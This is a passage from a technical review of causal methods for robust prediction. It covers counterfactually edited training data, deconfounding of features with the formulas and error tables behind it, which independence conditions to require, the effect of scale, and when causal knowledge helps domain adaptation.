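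They make this precise with a linear model that has reliable and spurious features, equally informative in the original data. If workers edit all the reliable features, training on the combined data finds the ideal model, which ignores the spurious ones. If workers edit only some of them, the rest look as useless as the spurious features. Let a be the edited share of the reliable signal. With all variances and signal strengths set to 1, the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is

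without edited data: 1/6

with edited data: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Editing is therefore harmful if a is below one half. This threshold comes from these two formulas, which are recalculated from the stated assumptions. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77.

To test the explanation, they sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs:

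| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: quantity changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on either kind of edit in the table improved accuracy on that kind and reduced it on the other three, as the explanation predicts. Other results fit less well. Training on insertions also helped with deletions. Training on replaced phrases, a broader type, helped with replaced words, insertions and deletions, but accuracy on replaced phrases themselves was slightly lower than with ordinary data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, training with replaced words beat ordinary data on all five types of edit tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples came from the edited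 data, so the model could still learn about the unedited features from the rest.

More varied edits seem to help. Joshi and He found that, with the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports better results in sentiment classification with freer, machine-written revisions than with minimal edits. These revisions also make the training text more varied in general, so the improvement may not come from removing spurious associations.

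### Deconfounding the training data alone

Even a perfect correction of the training data may not make predictions stable. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, gives the example of predicting a disease's severity from a symptom. Severity affects the symptom, and the patient's age affects both. Suppose we remove the association between age and severity from the training data and fit a model that uses only the symptom. A new patient's symptom still depends on their age, so the model's errors still depend on how age and severity are associated among the new patients.

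Write D for severity, A for age and M for the symptom, and let M := D + A + U, where D, A and the noise U each have variance 1. For a prediction bM, the mean squared error is

Var(D) − 2b Cov(M, D) + b² Var(M)

Correcting the training data changes b. But Cov(M, D) and Var(M) belong to the new patients, and both contain Cov(A, D). If the correlation between age and severity is 0.8 in the records, the errors for new patients are:

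| Training data and model inputs | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, symptom only | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Deconfounded, symptom only | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Records, symptom and age | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.65 |
| Deconfounded, symptom and age | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Deconfounding hardly matters for the model that receives only the symptom, but it matters a great deal for the model that also receives age. That model can subtract the effect of age from the symptom. Little and Badawy's digit classifier is like the first model, and CMLE's classifier for the treatment is like the second. Stability also comes with a higher error on patients like those in the records, 0.50 instead of 0.26.

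Chaibub Neto's remedy is to adjust the features of new patients as well:

1. In the training data, regress each feature on the label and the confounders.
2. Subtract the estimated contribution of the confounders from each feature, and train the model on the result.
3. For a new patient, subtract the same multiple of that patient's confounders before making a prediction.

In the example, this gives the same predictions as the last row of the table. The third step requires the new patient's age, but not the severity that the model has to predict.

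The simulations used data with ten features and nine test sets, in which the covariance between confounder and label ranged from 0.8 to −0.8. When the variance of the label stayed fixed, the method's average error was the same on all nine sets, while the errors of two methods that corrected only the training data varied. When the variance of the label also changed, the method's error changed too, but less than the others'. The proof and the simulations assume linear relations and a stable effect of the confounder on the features. The method also needs the confounder at test time, so it can't be used on most photographs taken from the web.

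### Which independence to require

A regression coefficient cannot subtract a confounder's contribution from an image or a text, so another approach constrains the prediction instead. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute, and whatever it affects in the input, would not change the prediction. This cannot be checked directly because nobody observes both versions of an input. But it implies a statistical independence that training can encourage with a penalty. Which independence to encourage depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

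Suppose the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the text of a review. Among reviews with the same opinion, an invariant prediction should be independent of the kind of product. But if opinions differ between kinds of product, predictions across all reviews should differ too, which is why Makar and colleagues' distance penalty needed weights.

Now suppose the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. A review gets a vote if it is clear or if it is about a book, because book readers vote generously. Half the reviews are clear and half are about books, independently of each other. Clarity is an invariant predictor, and it is independent of the product across all reviews. But among reviews with a vote, every non-book review is clear and only half the book reviews are. Penalizing dependence between the prediction and the product within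 each label would therefore penalize the correct predictor.

If reviews are selected for the dataset partly because of their votes and their product, the condition can change again even though the direction of causation stays the same. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can meet the right one and still depend on the attribute.

### The effect of scale

In theory, larger models and datasets should reduce the advantage of interventional training when a model predicts Y from X and T, but not when it predicts T.

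The experimental evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to train the same large model both ways at several sizes. Pretraining did help in one of the experiments above, where Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT lost less accuracy on the edited film reviews than the small recurrent network did. But on inference, a BERT model trained on the original examples lost more than 30 points when workers had edited the premise.

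More recent models haven't eliminated the problem. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Qwen3.5-27B often affirmed that erased objects were present, and pretrained forecasting models confused associations with effects even when they received the confounder. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says researchers tend to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use, and he disagrees for some critical applications. The available tests support him insofar as scale has not removed the errors, but they don't show whether interventional training would remove more of them.

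Pretrained models can also make causal adjustment easier. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) used the pretrained model TabPFN for the intermediate predictions that effect estimation requires, such as propensities. In its simulations, TabPFN had practical advantages over conventional learners and hand-picked combinations of them. The study covers only effect estimation, so it leaves open whether a predictor trained with propensity-based weights would do better on shifted data.

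### Strong and known shifts

Defenders of causal methods expect these methods to have an advantage when a shift is strong and someone knows what will change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a causally constrained model had higher error than an unconstrained one on data like the training data, but lower error once the correlations among the features changed.

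*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests ordinary training on data with a known confounder, the source of each example, whose association with the label changes between training and test. To check whether a network performs well at some point before it learns the shortcut, the paper selects the best checkpoint using the shifted data, which a real user could not do. Even then, accuracy on the worst-performing group stayed far below its level on data like the training data. Stopping training at a better time is therefore not enough, though this result alone doesn't show how much accuracy a deconfounding method would recover.

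*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out when causal knowledge helps a user who also has a few labelled examples from the new domain. For example, a user may need a skin cancer model for a new population. One candidate model uses only the causes of the disease. Another also uses a symptom, whose relation to the disease may have changed. The user trains both on plentiful old data, then uses the new examples to choose between them or combine them.

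For linear regression, they prove that the number of new examples needed is roughly

log(number of candidates) / Δ

where Δ is the gap in risk between the best candidate and the others. With a gap of 0.1 this is on the order of ten examples, and with a gap of 0.001 on the order of a thousand. With too few examples, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better candidate. In linear causal models, large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very different. In favourable cases, the number of new examples needed to come within ε of the lowest possible error falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is the difference between about 2,000 examples and about 20, ignoring constants.

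These results also fit the tabular study. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often wins on realistic data: the available domains usually aren't enough to identify the stable features, and those features may predict poorly. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features became better only under a strong shift. Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record system. In the second case, the hospital knows when the record system changed and can work out which entries the change affects, so it can decide in advance which associations the model should not use.
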